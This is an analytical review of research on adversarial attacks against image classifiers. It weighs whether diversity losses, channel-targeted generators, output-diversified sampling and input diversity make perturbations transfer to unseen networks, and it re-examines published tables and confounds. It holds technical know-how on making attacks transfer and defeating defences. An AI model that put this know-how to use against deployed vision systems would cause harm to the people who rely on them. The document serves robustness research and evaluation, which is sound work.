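The sweep also makes the targets less strictly unseen. Kim and colleagues' default weight of 1,000 did best against the networks they count as unseen in the main comparison. The generator received no gradients from those networks, but their outputs seem to have influenced its settings. The best of six noisy results also tends to look a little better than it would in a fresh test.

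### Importance weights or equal channels

Another ablation in the appendix may help explain why attention ranked first. Kim and colleagues removed the channel normalisation, which stops a few strong channels from dominating the attention representation. The success rate fell from 85.9% to 82.9% on the ensemble and from 80.7% to 72.0% on ResNet-v2.

Without this step, the attention-level attack was hardly better than the feature-level one. The two scored 82.9% and 82.5% on the ensemble, and their means over the four unseen networks were within 0.2 points of each other. The attention version was ahead by 2.8 points on Inception-v3 and behind by 4.7 on ResNet-v2. If the attack transferred because it weighted features by their importance for the true class, it should have kept some of its advantage.

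This fits the suspicion that the normalisation formula, if applied one channel at a time, cancels the importance weights and leaves features with equalised channels. It isn't a clean test, though, because Kim and colleagues describe the change as applying to the attention loss, and it is unclear whether normalisation was also removed from the diversity loss. The feature-level variant presumably kept the normalised attention loss, so the two attacks may differ in more than their diversity terms. A natural further test, missing here, would be to normalise the features in the feature-level variant.

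### Two numbers to treat with care

The ablation reports a success rate of 85.2% for the full attack on Inception-v3, but the main comparison reports 82.5% for the same surrogate and target. The other five numbers in the row match, so both rows evidently describe the same generator and one of the two figures is wrong. This is probably a copying error, since 85.2% also appears one block up in the same column of the main table, as the result for Inception-v3 when Inception-v4 is the surrogate. Kim's thesis contains the same mismatch.

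If 82.5% is correct, attention's gain over features shrinks from 8.7 to 6.0 points on Inception-v3, and from 4.5 to 3.8 points on average across the four networks. Attention would still come first, and the comparison between features and pixels would not change.

The pixel-level variant's ensemble score, 74.8%, matters more, because the largest gain from features over pixels, 7.7 points, depends on it. The score is 4.5 points below the mean for the four networks in the ensemble. For the feature-level and attention-level variants, the ensemble score is within a point of the mean, and with the other surrogates it is never more than 3.3 points below. FIA's ensemble score with this surrogate is also 74.8%. The match could be a coincidence, and there is no independent evidence of an error, but the score is the least typical in the table, so the mean gain of 2.4 points is a safer summary.

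### What the ablation leaves out

The comparison has no row without a diversity loss, so it doesn't show whether pixel and feature diversity help or harm the attack. Both would have helped if the attack had scored 70% on the ensemble without a diversity loss, but at 84% both would have done harm, pixel diversity more than feature diversity. The weight sweep includes zero, but only for the attention-level loss and a different surrogate, so it can't provide the missing baseline.

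Kim and colleagues also didn't measure how diverse the three sets of perturbations were. Their explanation requires the feature-level loss to have produced more varied features than the pixel-level loss, and the attention-level loss to have produced more varied attention than either. Checking this would require measuring the diversity of each set in pixels, in features and in attention. Without these measurements, the ablation compares three training objectives, not three known amounts or kinds of diversity. Kim and colleagues don't report tuning the diversity weight separately for each level, although distances at the three levels have different scales.

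### Later tests of the attack

By October 2026, apparently nobody had published a replication of the three-level ablation. The large benchmarks of transfer attacks compare complete methods and seldom test their components separately. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) covers five generator-based attacks, not including ADA. An iterative attack that combined several known improvements beat all five with a ResNet-152 surrogate and a budget of 8.

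Wang and colleagues included ADA in their 2026 benchmark, where it averaged 44.05% over eight classifiers and five defences and ranked sixth of seven generator-based attacks. The best, LTP, averaged 75.07%. LTP trains its generator to push the features of the perturbed image away from those of the clean one and uses no diversity loss, so a generator doesn't need one to transfer well.

Among the eight undefended classifiers, ADA did worst on the transformers, with 18.1% on ViT and 20.4% on PiT, compared with 53.5% and 69.7% for LTP. Wang and colleagues infer that diverse perturbations bring limited gains on such architectures. Their data don't establish this, because they didn't run ADA without its diversity loss. But the low rates do show that the original results are a poor guide to transfer to newer designs, since they all came from convolutional networks.

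The benchmark results roughly match the original paper's on convolutional targets. With their default ResNet-50 surrogate, Wang and colleagues report 89.4% for ADA on VGG16 and 75.9% on Inception-v3. Kim and colleagues reported 93.1% and 79.7% with their own ResNet surrogate.

Other results in the benchmark look odd. ADA fooled its surrogate, ResNet-50, only 71.7% of the time, whereas its success rate on the surrogate never fell below 93% in the original experiments. Against HGD, a defence that cleans up the image before classifying it, ADA succeeded 1.4% of the time, compared with 5.9% for plain I-FGSM and 25.4% to 97.3% for the other six generators. A difference in trained weights or image size might explain these results, so ADA's low average may partly reflect how the attack was set up.

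Repeating the ablation would take little computing power by current standards. Kim, Hong and Yoon released code and trained weights for *Attentive Diversity Attack (ADA)*, but their instructions give commands only for the default attack on Inception-v3, so anyone rerunning the comparison may have to write the pixel-level and feature-level variants themselves.

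## Other evidence on whether diversity raises transfer

Kim and colleagues compared three kinds of diversity loss with one another, but they compared only the attention-level loss with using no diversity loss. Other studies provide evidence on whether diversity helps. They varied the loss, the part of the network that each generator attacks, the directions in which an attack pushes the outputs, or the image the attack works on. Most also changed something besides diversity, which limits what their results can show about its effect.

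### Universal perturbations with a diversity loss

NAG, the generator trained with an output-level diversity loss, had a mean fooling rate of 65.68%, against 57.66% for the earlier algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. Mopuri and colleagues present this as a significant improvement of 8 points. But both averages combine success on the surrogate itself with transfer to other models. They also cover different sets of networks. NAG's average covers 49 surrogate-target pairs, while the older algorithm's covers 36 and has no results on ResNet-50.

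The next table leaves out ResNet-50 and separates surrogates from unseen networks. It adds *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* and Fast Feature Fool, two methods that need no real training images. Fast Feature Fool is an earlier attack that works on a network's activations and has no direct fooling objective. The figures are averages of the published rates over the same six networks.

| Method | Diversity loss | Training images | Fooling rate on the surrogate | Fooling rate on unseen networks |
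|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older universal algorithm | No | Real | 84.3% | 52.3% |
| NAG | Yes | Real | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* | Yes | Synthetic | 77.0% | 56.1% |
| Fast Feature Fool | No | None | 56.6% | 36.0% |

NAG's advantage in transfer is therefore 10.3 points, larger than the headline figure. It beat the older algorithm on 28 of the 30 pairings of a surrogate with an unseen network, and both exceptions had VGG-16 as the surrogate.

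However, NAG also introduced a new fooling loss and a generator, and either could have improved transfer without the diversity loss. Training the same generator with λ = 0 would test this, but neither NAG's experiments nor those in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* include such a run.

Comparing the two generators with each other gives some idea of how much else matters. They have nearly the same architecture and loss, and differ mainly in their training images, yet NAG is 6.5 points ahead on unseen networks. Real images in place of synthetic ones may thus account for a difference more than half as large as NAG's whole advantage over the older algorithm. (The number of training images also has a large effect on NAG's transfer.)

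One comparison in the table is more favourable to the diversity loss. The generator in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* is 7 points worse than the older algorithm on the surrogate but 4 points better on unseen networks, which is consistent with less overfitting. But a generator has to work on many images with one set of weights, and that may also reduce overfitting.

The number of labels needed to cover 95% of predictions, a flawed measure of set diversity, also suggests that diversity raises transfer. On VGG-F, this number was 173 with the older algorithm, 212 with the generator from *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, and 257 with NAG. The average fooling rates on unseen networks rose in the same order, from 50.4% to 54.2% to 60.3%. This is very weak evidence of a connection, though, because the three methods differ in so many other ways.

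Variety alone is not enough to change many labels. Random noise patterns are about as unrelated in pixels as possible, but with the same budget of 10 per pixel value, they change only 10.3% of labels on average.

NAG comes closest to changing diversity alone in its choice of code length. Shorter codes gave more visual variety at similar fooling rates. If variety raised mean success much, the shorter codes should have done better. But Mopuri and colleagues judged the variety by eye, gave no figures, and didn't say whether the fooling rates include unseen networks.

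NAG's results also show that perturbations from the same set can transfer unevenly. The fooling rates of perturbations from the VGG-F generator had a standard deviation of 1.8 points on VGG-F but 8.5 points on VGG-16. This was the most extreme case. Across all pairs, the standard deviation averaged 3.2 points on unseen networks and 2.2 on surrogates. An attacker therefore can't tell from the surrogate which perturbations will transfer well.

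Perturbations can vary without becoming less effective on the surrogate. Mopuri and colleagues generated perturbations from ten points along the line between two latent codes of the ResNet-152 generator. The perturbations changed gradually from one point to the next, while their fooling rates on ResNet-152 stayed between 87.3% and 88.2%. The researchers didn't repeat the test on unseen networks.

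### Generators aimed at different channels

Instead of pushing the outputs of one generator apart, one can train several generators with different aims. Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, gave each generator a single channel of the surrogate to disrupt. (They call a channel a neuron.)

Their starting point was LTP, the generator-based attack that pushes a whole layer's features away from those of the clean image. They noticed that it adds nearly the same circular texture to every image. Of the 512 channels in the layer it attacks, about 83% hardly change, and those that change most respond to similar circular patterns. LTP's loss may encourage this, because it rewards the squared distance

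‖f_l(x) − f_l(x′)‖²

where f_l is the output of layer l and x′ is the perturbed image. Changing one channel by 10 adds 100 to this sum, while changing ten channels by 1 adds only 10. Nakka and Alahi replaced it with the squared distance in one channel j:

‖f_l^j(x) − f_l^j(x′)‖²

Training 512 full generators would have been too expensive, so they proceeded in stages:

1. Train one generator for each of the 512 channels in layer 18 of VGG16, using about 3% of the ImageNet training images.
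2. Rank the generators by how often their perturbations fool DenseNet121, a second network.
3. Train the top 40 on the full ImageNet training set.

The tests used 41 networks, 5,000 images and a budget of 10 queries. With a budget of k queries, the attacker tries the first k generators in the ranking and succeeds if any changes the label. The table gives fooling rates in per cent. BIA is an attack similar to LTP that uses cosine similarity. The last row is the average over all 41 networks.

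| Networks | Best earlier attack, one query | NAT, one query | NAT, 10 queries | NAT, 40 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional | 71.5 (LTP) | 84.0 | 93.9 | 96.2 |
| 7 transformers | 18.9 (BIA) | 25.0 | 44.9 | 53.5 |
| 18 hybrid or efficient designs | 35.4 (LTP) | 53.6 | 74.1 | 79.1 |
| All 41 | 44.6 (LTP) | 60.6 | 76.8 | 81.4 |

With one query, NAT beats LTP by 16 points. Set diversity can't explain this gain, because the attacker uses one generator and makes one attempt per image. If anything, NAT's generator has a narrower objective than LTP's.

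Much of the one-query gain may come from searching 512 channels for a good one, rather than from the narrower aim. The generator aimed at channel 241 produces a circular pattern much like LTP's and averages 43.4%, slightly less than LTP's 44.6%. Attacking certain other channels works much better, and the best generator, aimed at channel 391, averages 64.4%.

That search doesn't depend heavily on DenseNet121. When Nakka and Alahi ranked the generators on VGG16 itself, the top generator still outperformed the earlier attacks, and with 40 queries the fooling rates fell by no more than about 2 points in any of the three groups. Nor are the other generators poor. All 40 together average 51.3%, still above LTP. (Nakka and Alahi count 37 of the 40 as better than the earlier attacks, but five of their published averages are below LTP's.)

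The gain from several queries depends on variety, since 40 copies of the same perturbation would do no better than one. Nakka and Alahi put the gain at more than 20% for a small query budget. Averaged over all the networks, ten queries add 16 points to the one-query result, a relative gain of about 27%, and 40 add 21 points.

Some of the differences between generators are clearly useful. The generator for channel 391 did best on 23 of the 41 networks, but on ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design, the generator for channel 124 reached 84.1%, compared with 70.9% for the first-ranked generator.

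The sets of images that the generators fool still overlap heavily. On ViT-B/16, the first ten generators have fooling rates between 11% and 18%. If they succeeded independently, at least one of them would fool about 81% of images. The actual figure is 33.2%, so the others evidently fail on most images that one generator fails to fool. Nakka and Alahi note that some of the top 40 may target similar concepts.

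They gave the earlier attacks only one query, so they left out the most useful comparison, which is with several LTP generators trained from different random starting weights. Ten of these would probably also fool a model on more images together than one does. The results therefore show that a set of 40 specialised generators has high any-of-k success, but not how much of that success comes from aiming them at different channels.

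The same pattern appeared on classifiers for birds, cars and aircraft trained on other datasets. Their average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 40.9% under one NAT perturbation and to 18.0% under the best of ten. The strongest earlier attack in that comparison, FACL, reduced it to 44.1%. One NAT generator was therefore only slightly better than FACL, and most of the improvement came from having ten attempts.

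### Random directions in the output

Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, tested variety in outputs more directly. Their method, output diversified sampling (ODS), draws a random direction in the space of class scores and finds the pixel change that moves the scores in that direction. It needs neither a generator nor a diversity loss.

Let s(x) be the network's scores before the softmax, one per class. ODS draws a weight between −1 and 1 for every class, which gives a vector w, and computes

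v = ∇ₓ(w · s(x)) / ‖∇ₓ(w · s(x))‖

If the classes are cat, dog and horse and w is (−0.8, 0.9, 0.1), v is the pixel direction that most rapidly raises the "dog" score and lowers the "cat" score. Another draw of w might favour "horse" or "cat". Each v therefore changes the scores differently and need not cause a wrong answer.

The gradient in the formula equals Jᵀw, where J is the Jacobian of the scores, so it always lies among the input directions that affect the scores. ODS therefore avoids the details that don't affect the scores, which make pixel diversity easy to achieve.

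Tashiro and colleagues then checked whether this variety carries over to another network. They computed ODS directions on VGG19, added them to 100 images, and measured the distance between ResNet-50's outputs for different perturbations of the same image. The average distance was 0.79, compared with 0.07 for Gaussian noise of the same size. The variety did not carry over when they used networks with random weights as surrogates.

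This is good evidence that output-level variety can extend beyond the surrogate, but it doesn't show that varied perturbations fool the target more often. Tashiro and colleagues never tested ODS by itself as a transfer attack, and they note in an appendix that they don't discuss combining it with such attacks. In one experiment they started from images made by an existing transfer attack, but they used ODS only to guide the queries that followed.

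Their main results concern attacks that query the target and use its outputs to adjust the perturbation. SimBA tries one direction at a time and keeps each change that brings the target closer to an error. With ODS directions, it needed an average of 242 queries to fool ResNet-50, compared with 909 with its usual directions. For targeted attacks, the average fell from 7,114 to 3,503. But the ODS version had access to four surrogates and the original had none, so part of the reduction may come from having information about similar networks.

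A comparison with P-RGF reduces this problem. Both P-RGF and the ODS version of the same attack estimate the target's gradient from queries, with the help of one surrogate. P-RGF uses the surrogate to guess the gradient of the loss, while ODS uses it to choose varied directions. The varied directions were more useful in this comparison. With ResNet-34 as the surrogate and a Euclidean budget, P-RGF needed 211 queries on average and ODS needed 133. For targeted attacks, P-RGF needed 2,296 and ODS needed 1,043.

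In the most informative comparison, which is in the appendix, Tashiro and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack with three kinds of direction: Gaussian noise, ODS, and a narrower version of ODS in which w always raises the score of one other class and lowers the score of the original class. The attack starts from an image that the target already misclassifies and moves it closer to the original, using only the predicted labels. The table gives the median Euclidean size of the perturbation, so lower is better.

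| Directions | Untargeted, 1,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 queries | Targeted, 1,000 queries | Targeted, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 45.07 | 4.30 | 73.94 | 27.05 |
| Away from the original class | 7.65 | 2.01 | 28.16 | 16.59 |
| ODS | 7.57 | 0.57 | 27.24 | 3.76 |

Comparing the last two rows nearly isolates the effect of diversity, since both methods use gradients of a surrogate's scores and differ mainly in which output directions they allow. Diversity made little difference in the early queries. The two methods were nearly equal after 1,000 queries, and the narrower version was slightly ahead before that. After 10,000 queries, the version with more varied directions produced perturbations about a quarter the size of the narrower version's.

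Tashiro and colleagues found something similar when they used ODS to choose starting points for attacks on a network whose weights they had. A single ODS start was sometimes worse than an ordinary random start, because the direction ODS picked could lead to a poor local optimum. ODS did better with more restarts, and after 20 it lowered the accuracy of a defended CIFAR-10 classifier to 44.45%, compared with 46.06% for ordinary starts. Both results suggest that output diversity may raise the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds without raising the average success rate.

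The benefit also depends on how similar the surrogate is to the target, because directions that matter to one network can be a poor choice for exploring another that was trained differently. Against an adversarially trained ResNeXt-101, SimBA without a surrogate needed 2,824 queries and succeeded 89% of the time. ODS with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate needed 4,337 queries and succeeded 80% of the time. With an adversarially trained surrogate, ODS needed 1,066 queries and succeeded 98% of the time.

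### Varying the image instead of the perturbation

The cleanest evidence that "diversity" raises transfer concerns input diversity, the random resizing and padding introduced by Xie and colleagues. They added only this transformation and kept the surrogate, budget and iterative attack the same. Average success on unseen networks rose from 15.6% to 36.9% across the 12 pairs of ordinary networks they tested.

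Xie and colleagues attribute the gain to reduced overfitting. Resizing the image differently at each step prevents the attack from relying on adjustments that work only at one size. They also tried rotation and flipping, and found that resizing with padding transferred best.

Their results are a reason not to give diversity too much credit for transfer. Momentum, which averages gradients over successive steps, raised mean success from 15.6% to 41.4% without any transformation, and combining it with input diversity gave 65.3%. An attack can therefore transfer much better without added variety if its steps depend less on a single noisy gradient. Against three adversarially trained networks, input diversity alone raised success only from 3.3% to 6.6%.

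All the surrogates in these tests had ordinary training. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate with an adversarially trained one. They attacked four unseen networks using 1,000 ImageNet images, a perturbation budget of 16, and the momentum attack, either without input diversity or with it at every step. The table gives success rates in per cent, first without and then with input diversity.

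| Target | Ordinary surrogate | Adversarially trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 51.9 → 66.5 | 86.0 → 80.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 34.9 → 49.2 | 82.3 → 75.5 |
| Swin-B | 40.9 → 54.1 | 68.6 → 55.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 48.3 → 64.6 | 66.9 → 50.7 |
| Mean | 44.0 → 58.6 | 76.0 → 65.7 |

For every target, input diversity improved transfer from the ordinary surrogate and reduced it from the adversarially trained one. Jiang and Chen named the effect after the way the two curves separate as the probability of transforming the image rises. The adversarially trained surrogate still transferred better with input diversity, but its lead shrank from 32 points to about 7.

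These differences are too large to be explained by the choice of test images. Jiang and Chen also resampled the four targets, which better reflects how the result might vary on other networks. The 95% intervals were 7.2 to 16.9 points for the loss and 16.7 to 19.1 points for the gain, counting only images that the target classifies correctly when clean. Four targets are a small sample, but the direction is consistent.

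The effect was weaker on smaller images. On CIFAR-10, two adversarially trained surrogates lost 8.4 and 7.1 points when the attack applied the transformation at every step. The ordinary surrogate gained 3.9 points when the attack applied it at 40% of steps, and almost nothing when the attack applied it at every step. On CIFAR-100, the effect was within 1.5 points of zero and didn't follow the predicted pattern.

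Their explanation treats the surrogate's gradient as an imperfect estimate of a direction that would fool other networks. Its error has two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Transforming the image adds bias because it moves the gradient away from the original image's gradient. Averaging over many transformed images reduces variance, the part of the gradient that changes erratically with small changes to the input. Suppose, for illustration, that this adds 1 to the squared bias and halves the variance. The error then falls from 8 to 5 for a noisy surrogate with a variance of 8, but rises from 1 to 1.5 for a smoother one with a variance of 1. Adversarial training tends to make gradients smoother, which leaves little variance to remove.

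In Jiang and Chen's measurements, input diversity shifted the gradient by a similar amount on both kinds of surrogate but reduced the variance only where the gradient was noisy. In a separate test, resizing the image did about four times as much harm as shifting it. They call the explanation only a candidate because their mathematical argument assumes that the transformation acts on the gradient as a fixed linear operation, and their measurements show that it doesn't.

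They also used the explanation to predict whether input diversity would help, based on a simple measure of how much the gradient changes near the clean image. They fixed their predictions before running the attack on seven new ImageNet surrogates, and report that the measure predicted the direction of the effect. On CIFAR-100 it was right for only three of seven surrogates. It also had no measured advantage over knowing how the surrogate was trained.

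The Scissors Effect offers only indirect evidence about diversity losses, which share a rationale with input diversity. If a diversity loss improves transfer by keeping the attack from overfitting to an erratic surrogate, it should help less when the surrogate is smoother. Kim and colleagues, Mopuri and colleagues, and Nakka and Alahi all used ordinary surrogates for their generators, so any benefit they found might not carry over to adversarially trained surrogates.

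### Making one perturbation act alike everywhere

In *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022) report that targeted attacks transfer better when a single perturbation is made to have the same effect across different regions of one image, which looks like the opposite of diversity. They add the perturbation to the whole image and to a randomly cropped and enlarged part of it, push both towards the target class, and reward similarity between the surrogate's features for the two.

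The idea is that a universal perturbation can't rely on the details of any one image, so its own features have to dominate those of the image it is added to. Training on many images achieves this but requires a dataset. Different crops of a single image can substitute for the dataset.

This doesn't contradict set diversity, because the two losses compare different things:

- Self-universality makes f(x + δ) and f(x_crop + δ) alike, with one perturbation on two images.
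- Set diversity makes f(x + δ₁) and f(x + δ₂) different, with two perturbations on one image.

A set of perturbations can be both universal and diverse. Each of NAG's perturbations works on most images, yet they differ from one another. The universal perturbations that Park and colleagues computed for different kinds of bird are an even clearer example.

Requiring a perturbation to work on every region rules out many solutions, so the members of a set have less room to differ. With a fixed budget, a large weight on either loss could easily make the other harder to optimize.

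Self-universality also addresses overfitting more directly than a diversity loss, which does not test whether a perturbation depends on an accidental detail of the image. A perturbation that does will probably fail on another crop, so self-universality penalises it.

Despite its name, input diversity resembles self-universality more than a diversity loss. It varies the image and rewards a perturbation that keeps working across the variations. The large gains that Xie and colleagues found are therefore better read as support for consistent perturbations than for varied sets of them.

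Consistency doesn't always improve transfer. Park and colleagues found that image-specific perturbations transferred better than universal ones. A perturbation that has to work on every image may lose too much strength on each, while having to work across the regions of a single image is a milder requirement. With input diversity on an adversarially trained surrogate, the consistency requirement also hurt transfer more than it helped.

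## What confounds the comparison and how a fair test would look

Replacing a pixel distance with a feature distance in a diversity loss changes the kind of variety it rewards, how strongly it influences training, and how much attack strength the generator loses in exchange for variety. Whole attacks also differ in training images, surrogate models and compute, which further confounds comparisons between them. Several of these factors can change transfer by more than the published differences between pixel-level and feature-level losses.

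### One weight for distances of different size

In the three-level ablation, the diversity weight of 1,000 multiplies whatever distance the loss measures. Inception networks take images of 299 × 299 pixels, or 268,203 values. With a budget of 16 and pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, two perturbed versions of one image differ by at most 2 · 16/255 in each value. Their Euclidean distance is therefore at most

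(2 · 16/255) · √268,203 ≈ 65

Two independent random patterns at the edge of the budget would be about 46 apart.

Kim and colleagues normalise each attention map to length 1 with the formula A_k = α_k A′_k / ‖α_k A′_k‖, which limits how far apart two maps can be. The last convolutional layer of these networks outputs only values of zero or more, and the formula multiplies them by squared weights, so no entry in a map is negative. The angle between two maps therefore can't exceed 90 degrees, and their distance can't exceed √2. If the norm covers each of C channels separately, every channel has length 1 and the limit becomes √(2C), where C is 1,536 for Inception-ResNet-v2, the surrogate in the ablation.

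| What the loss compares | Largest possible distance |
|---|---|
| Perturbed images | 65 |
| Attention maps, each channel normalised separately | 55 |
| Attention maps, all channels normalised together | 1.4 |
| Features without normalisation | no fixed limit |

If the norm covers all channels together, pixel distances can be about 46 times as large as attention distances. A pixel weight of 1,000 would then act roughly like an attention weight of 46,000. Success had already fallen at 10,000 in the weight sweep, so the pixel-level loss could have ranked last simply because it was too strong. If the norm covers one channel at a time, as Kim and colleagues' wording suggests, the two distances have similar upper limits and the objection mostly disappears. The code they released with the attack should show which reading is right.

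The scale of the feature-level loss is harder to determine. On Inception-v3, Kim and colleagues report an average distance of 0.859 between the features of clean and perturbed images. If the feature-level loss used features on that scale, the features of two perturbed images would be at most about 1.7 apart on average, far less than the 46 for random pixel patterns. But they don't explain how they scaled those features.

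These limits are only a rough guide, because training follows gradients. The Euclidean distance between two images has a gradient of length 1 with respect to either image, however far apart they are. The gradient of an attention distance has to pass back through the network, which can stretch or shrink it. Comparing average gradient lengths at the generator's output would show directly how strongly each loss influences the generator. The pixel-level variant still fooled the surrogate on 91.7% of images, only 1.3 points below the attention-level variant, which is some evidence that the pixel-level loss did not overwhelm the attack.

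### How much strength the variety costs

A generator uses the same perturbation budget to fool the classifier and to vary its output. Suppose it changes every pixel value by the full 16, using a fixed attack pattern for most values and letting the latent code choose the signs of the rest at random. If a fraction q of the values depends on the code, two outputs lie about 65 · √(q/2) apart. If every pixel value contributes equally to the attack, the fixed pattern keeps a fraction 1 − q of its first-order effect.

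| Share of values that vary with the code | Distance between outputs | Remaining effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 5% | 10 | 95% |
| 20% | 21 | 80% |
| 50% | 33 | 50% |
| 100% | 46 | 0% |

A little noise produces a lot of measured diversity because distance grows with the square root of the fraction of values that vary. Varying 5% of the values gives more than a fifth of the distance that pure noise would. A feature-level loss provides little reward for noise that barely affects the surrogate's features, so even at the same weight, it could weaken the attack by a different amount than a pixel-level loss.

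A pixel-level loss can also make perturbations larger, so two attacks with the same cap of 16 can change pixel values by quite different amounts on average. Papers often report only the cap.

Matching the attacks by their success on the surrogate doesn't solve this problem. Xie and colleagues found that transforming the image at every step tends to give much higher success on unseen models but lower success on the surrogate. Success rates near 100% also hide differences in strength. A perturbation that leaves the true class at 40% probability and one that leaves it at 1% can both count as successes, though the second could weaken more on another network and still succeed. The average classification loss would be more informative.

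### The number of training images

Mopuri and colleagues trained NAG against ResNet-152 with training sets of five sizes. They measured transfer as the mean fooling rate on GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-50.

| Training images | Fooling rate on the surrogate | Mean on three unseen networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 61.54% | 39.46% |
| 2,000 | 73.19% | 45.12% |
| 4,000 | 78.18% | 51.87% |
| 10,000 | 87.24% | 62.94% |
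| 50,000 | 91.16% | 67.45% |

Transfer rose by 28 points with no change to the diversity loss. In the three-level ablation, feature-level objectives outperformed pixel-level ones by an average of only 2.4 points.

Most of the rise in transfer probably reflects a stronger attack, since the fooling rate on the surrogate also rose by almost 30 points. But the fooling rate on unseen models grew from 64% to 74% of the surrogate rate, which is consistent with less overfitting. Longer training may also have contributed. With batches of 32 and at most 100 passes through the data, 1,000 images allow about 3,100 updates, while 50,000 allow about 156,000.

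*Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* reports that the number of images hardly affects fooling rates, which were high even with 100 images. But this experiment tested only the surrogate, ResNet-50, so it could not detect an effect on transfer. The finding still conflicts with NAG's results on the surrogate, perhaps because the generator took the image as input and was trained with a different loss.

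Kim and colleagues trained all three variants in their ablation on the same 10,000 images, so the amount of data can't explain the ranking, but it could limit how far the ranking generalises. If a diversity loss improves transfer by reducing overfitting, it should help less when a larger training set already reduces it.

### Which surrogates, and how similar the targets are

Training NAG on four surrogates raised its mean fooling rate on CaffeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 to 76.40%, from 71.26% with VGG-16, the best single surrogate. The other three single surrogates gave 60% to 62%, so the gain over the average single surrogate was 13 points.

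The figure of 71.26% is doubtful. In the main results table of the same paper, the VGG-16 generator's rates on those three networks average only 64.4%. For the other single surrogates, the two sets of results agree to within 3 points. Both figures are averages over ten perturbations, so sampling variation is unlikely to produce a gap of almost 7 points. One figure could be an error, or the two could come from separately trained generators. In the second case, retraining alone can change transfer by more than any average difference in the three-level ablation. If 64.4% is right, the gain from using four surrogates is 12 points.

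Mopuri and colleagues also make a misleading comparison between a generator trained on all seven networks, which had a mean fooling rate of 80.07%, and the best generator trained on a single surrogate, which had 72.62%. The seven-network generator was tested only on networks used in its training, while six of the seven rates averaged for the single-surrogate generator measure transfer to unseen networks.

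The similarity of surrogate and target has an even larger effect. NAG's seven networks include three pairs with closely related designs: VGG-F and CaffeNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19, and ResNet-50 and ResNet-152. The published rates average 75.7% for transfer within these pairs and 59.6% for all other transfers. An average over "unseen" models therefore depends heavily on how many of them are closely related to the surrogate. A diversity loss could lower transfer to related models while raising it elsewhere, as seemed to happen with Inception-v4 in Kim and colleagues' weight sweep, so the two groups need separate averages.

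### Tuning and computing effort

Kim and colleagues chose the best of six diversity weights on networks from their main comparison, which could have inflated their results. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose all six weights are equally good, but their measured success rates vary with a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points. This figure combines 1.3 points from the choice of test images with an illustrative 2 points from random variation in training. The best of the six would then look about 3 points better than it is, on average.

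This kind of luck could inflate the main results for Inception-v3, the surrogate used in the sweep, but not the ablation results, which come from a different surrogate and newly trained generators. A real advantage from tuning would still carry over to the ablation, and Kim and colleagues report tuning the weight only for the attention-level loss.

A generator and an iterative attack can use very different amounts of computation, which confounds a comparison between them. Kim and colleagues trained their generator on 10,000 images, using each one 100 times with two latent codes, for a total of two million perturbed images. A basic ten-step attack on the 1,000 test images needs only 10,000 gradient computations. Training a generator can be worthwhile for an attacker with many images, but the comparison does not show how well an iterative attack would do with a similar amount of computation.

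The ten-step attacks may also have used less of the budget than the generators. Each step changed a pixel value by at most 1.6, so a value could reach the limit of 16 only if all ten steps went in the same direction. A single step the other way would leave it at 12.8 or less. A generator can change every value by the full 16 in one pass.

Kim and colleagues also tested perturbation budgets of 4, 8 and 12, where their attack beat FIA by an average of 7.7 points on the combined unseen networks. If the iterative attacks kept their step size of 1.6, they could easily have reached these smaller budgets, so failure to reach the budget would not explain the lead.

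### How rankings change with the protocol

Much of Kim and colleagues' case depends on beating FIA, because it was the strongest earlier attack in their experiments. Wang and colleagues tested FIA again in their 2026 benchmark and got quite different results. The comparison below includes VMI-FGSM, a 2021 attack that steadies each step by also using gradients at nearby points.

| Experiment | Surrogate | FIA on Inception-v3 | VMI-FGSM on Inception-v3 |
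|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | ResNet-v2 | 81.2% | 72.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 40.2% | 57.3% |

Both experiments used a budget of 16 and images from the same 2017 competition. Their surrogates had different designs, and Wang and colleagues also resized the images to 224 × 224. Across the seven unseen, undefended classifiers in the benchmark, FIA averages 39.4% and VMI-FGSM 54.6%. Beating FIA is therefore less impressive under the newer protocol.

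The rank of Kim and colleagues' own attack also depends on what the average includes. It ranks sixth among the generator-based attacks when the average includes the surrogate and the defences, but fourth, with an average of 53.5%, when only the seven unseen, undefended classifiers are counted. LTP, the overall winner, does not lead in every test either. Against DiffPure, a defence that uses an image generator to remove perturbations, LTP succeeds 26.0% of the time, compared with 46.9% for another attack, DSVA.

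Wang and colleagues found that several later gradient-based attacks did worse than VMI-FGSM, and they see this as a sign of unfair comparisons in the literature. They recommend comparing attacks mainly within the same category and reporting how much computation each attack uses.

Some of their other recommendations concern details that papers easily omit. Newer standard weights for ResNet models are more robust than the old ones, so one "ResNet-50" can be harder to fool than another. Some studies test perturbed images as unrounded numbers, whereas a real attacker usually has to save them as image files. Saving rounds each pixel value to a whole number, and formats such as JPEG also discard fine detail. Rounding and compression could both erase some pixel-level diversity.

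*Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) is an older example that bears more directly on the level at which a loss is applied. It tests six attack losses in two frameworks, a direct one that optimises a single pattern and one that trains a generator. One loss works on intermediate features and the other five on the network's final outputs, but none is a set-diversity loss. The table gives mean fooling rates on four unseen networks after training on ImageNet.

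| Loss | ResNet-50, direct | ResNet-50, generator | VGG-19, direct | VGG-19, generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise intermediate activations | 35.1% | 73.7% | 45.3% | 47.3% |
| Reduce cosine similarity to the clean output | 71.3% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 56.8% |
| Raise another class above the original | 57.0% | 76.1% | 43.6% | 49.3% |
| Lower the original class's probability | 59.9% | 77.6% | 52.8% | 60.8% |
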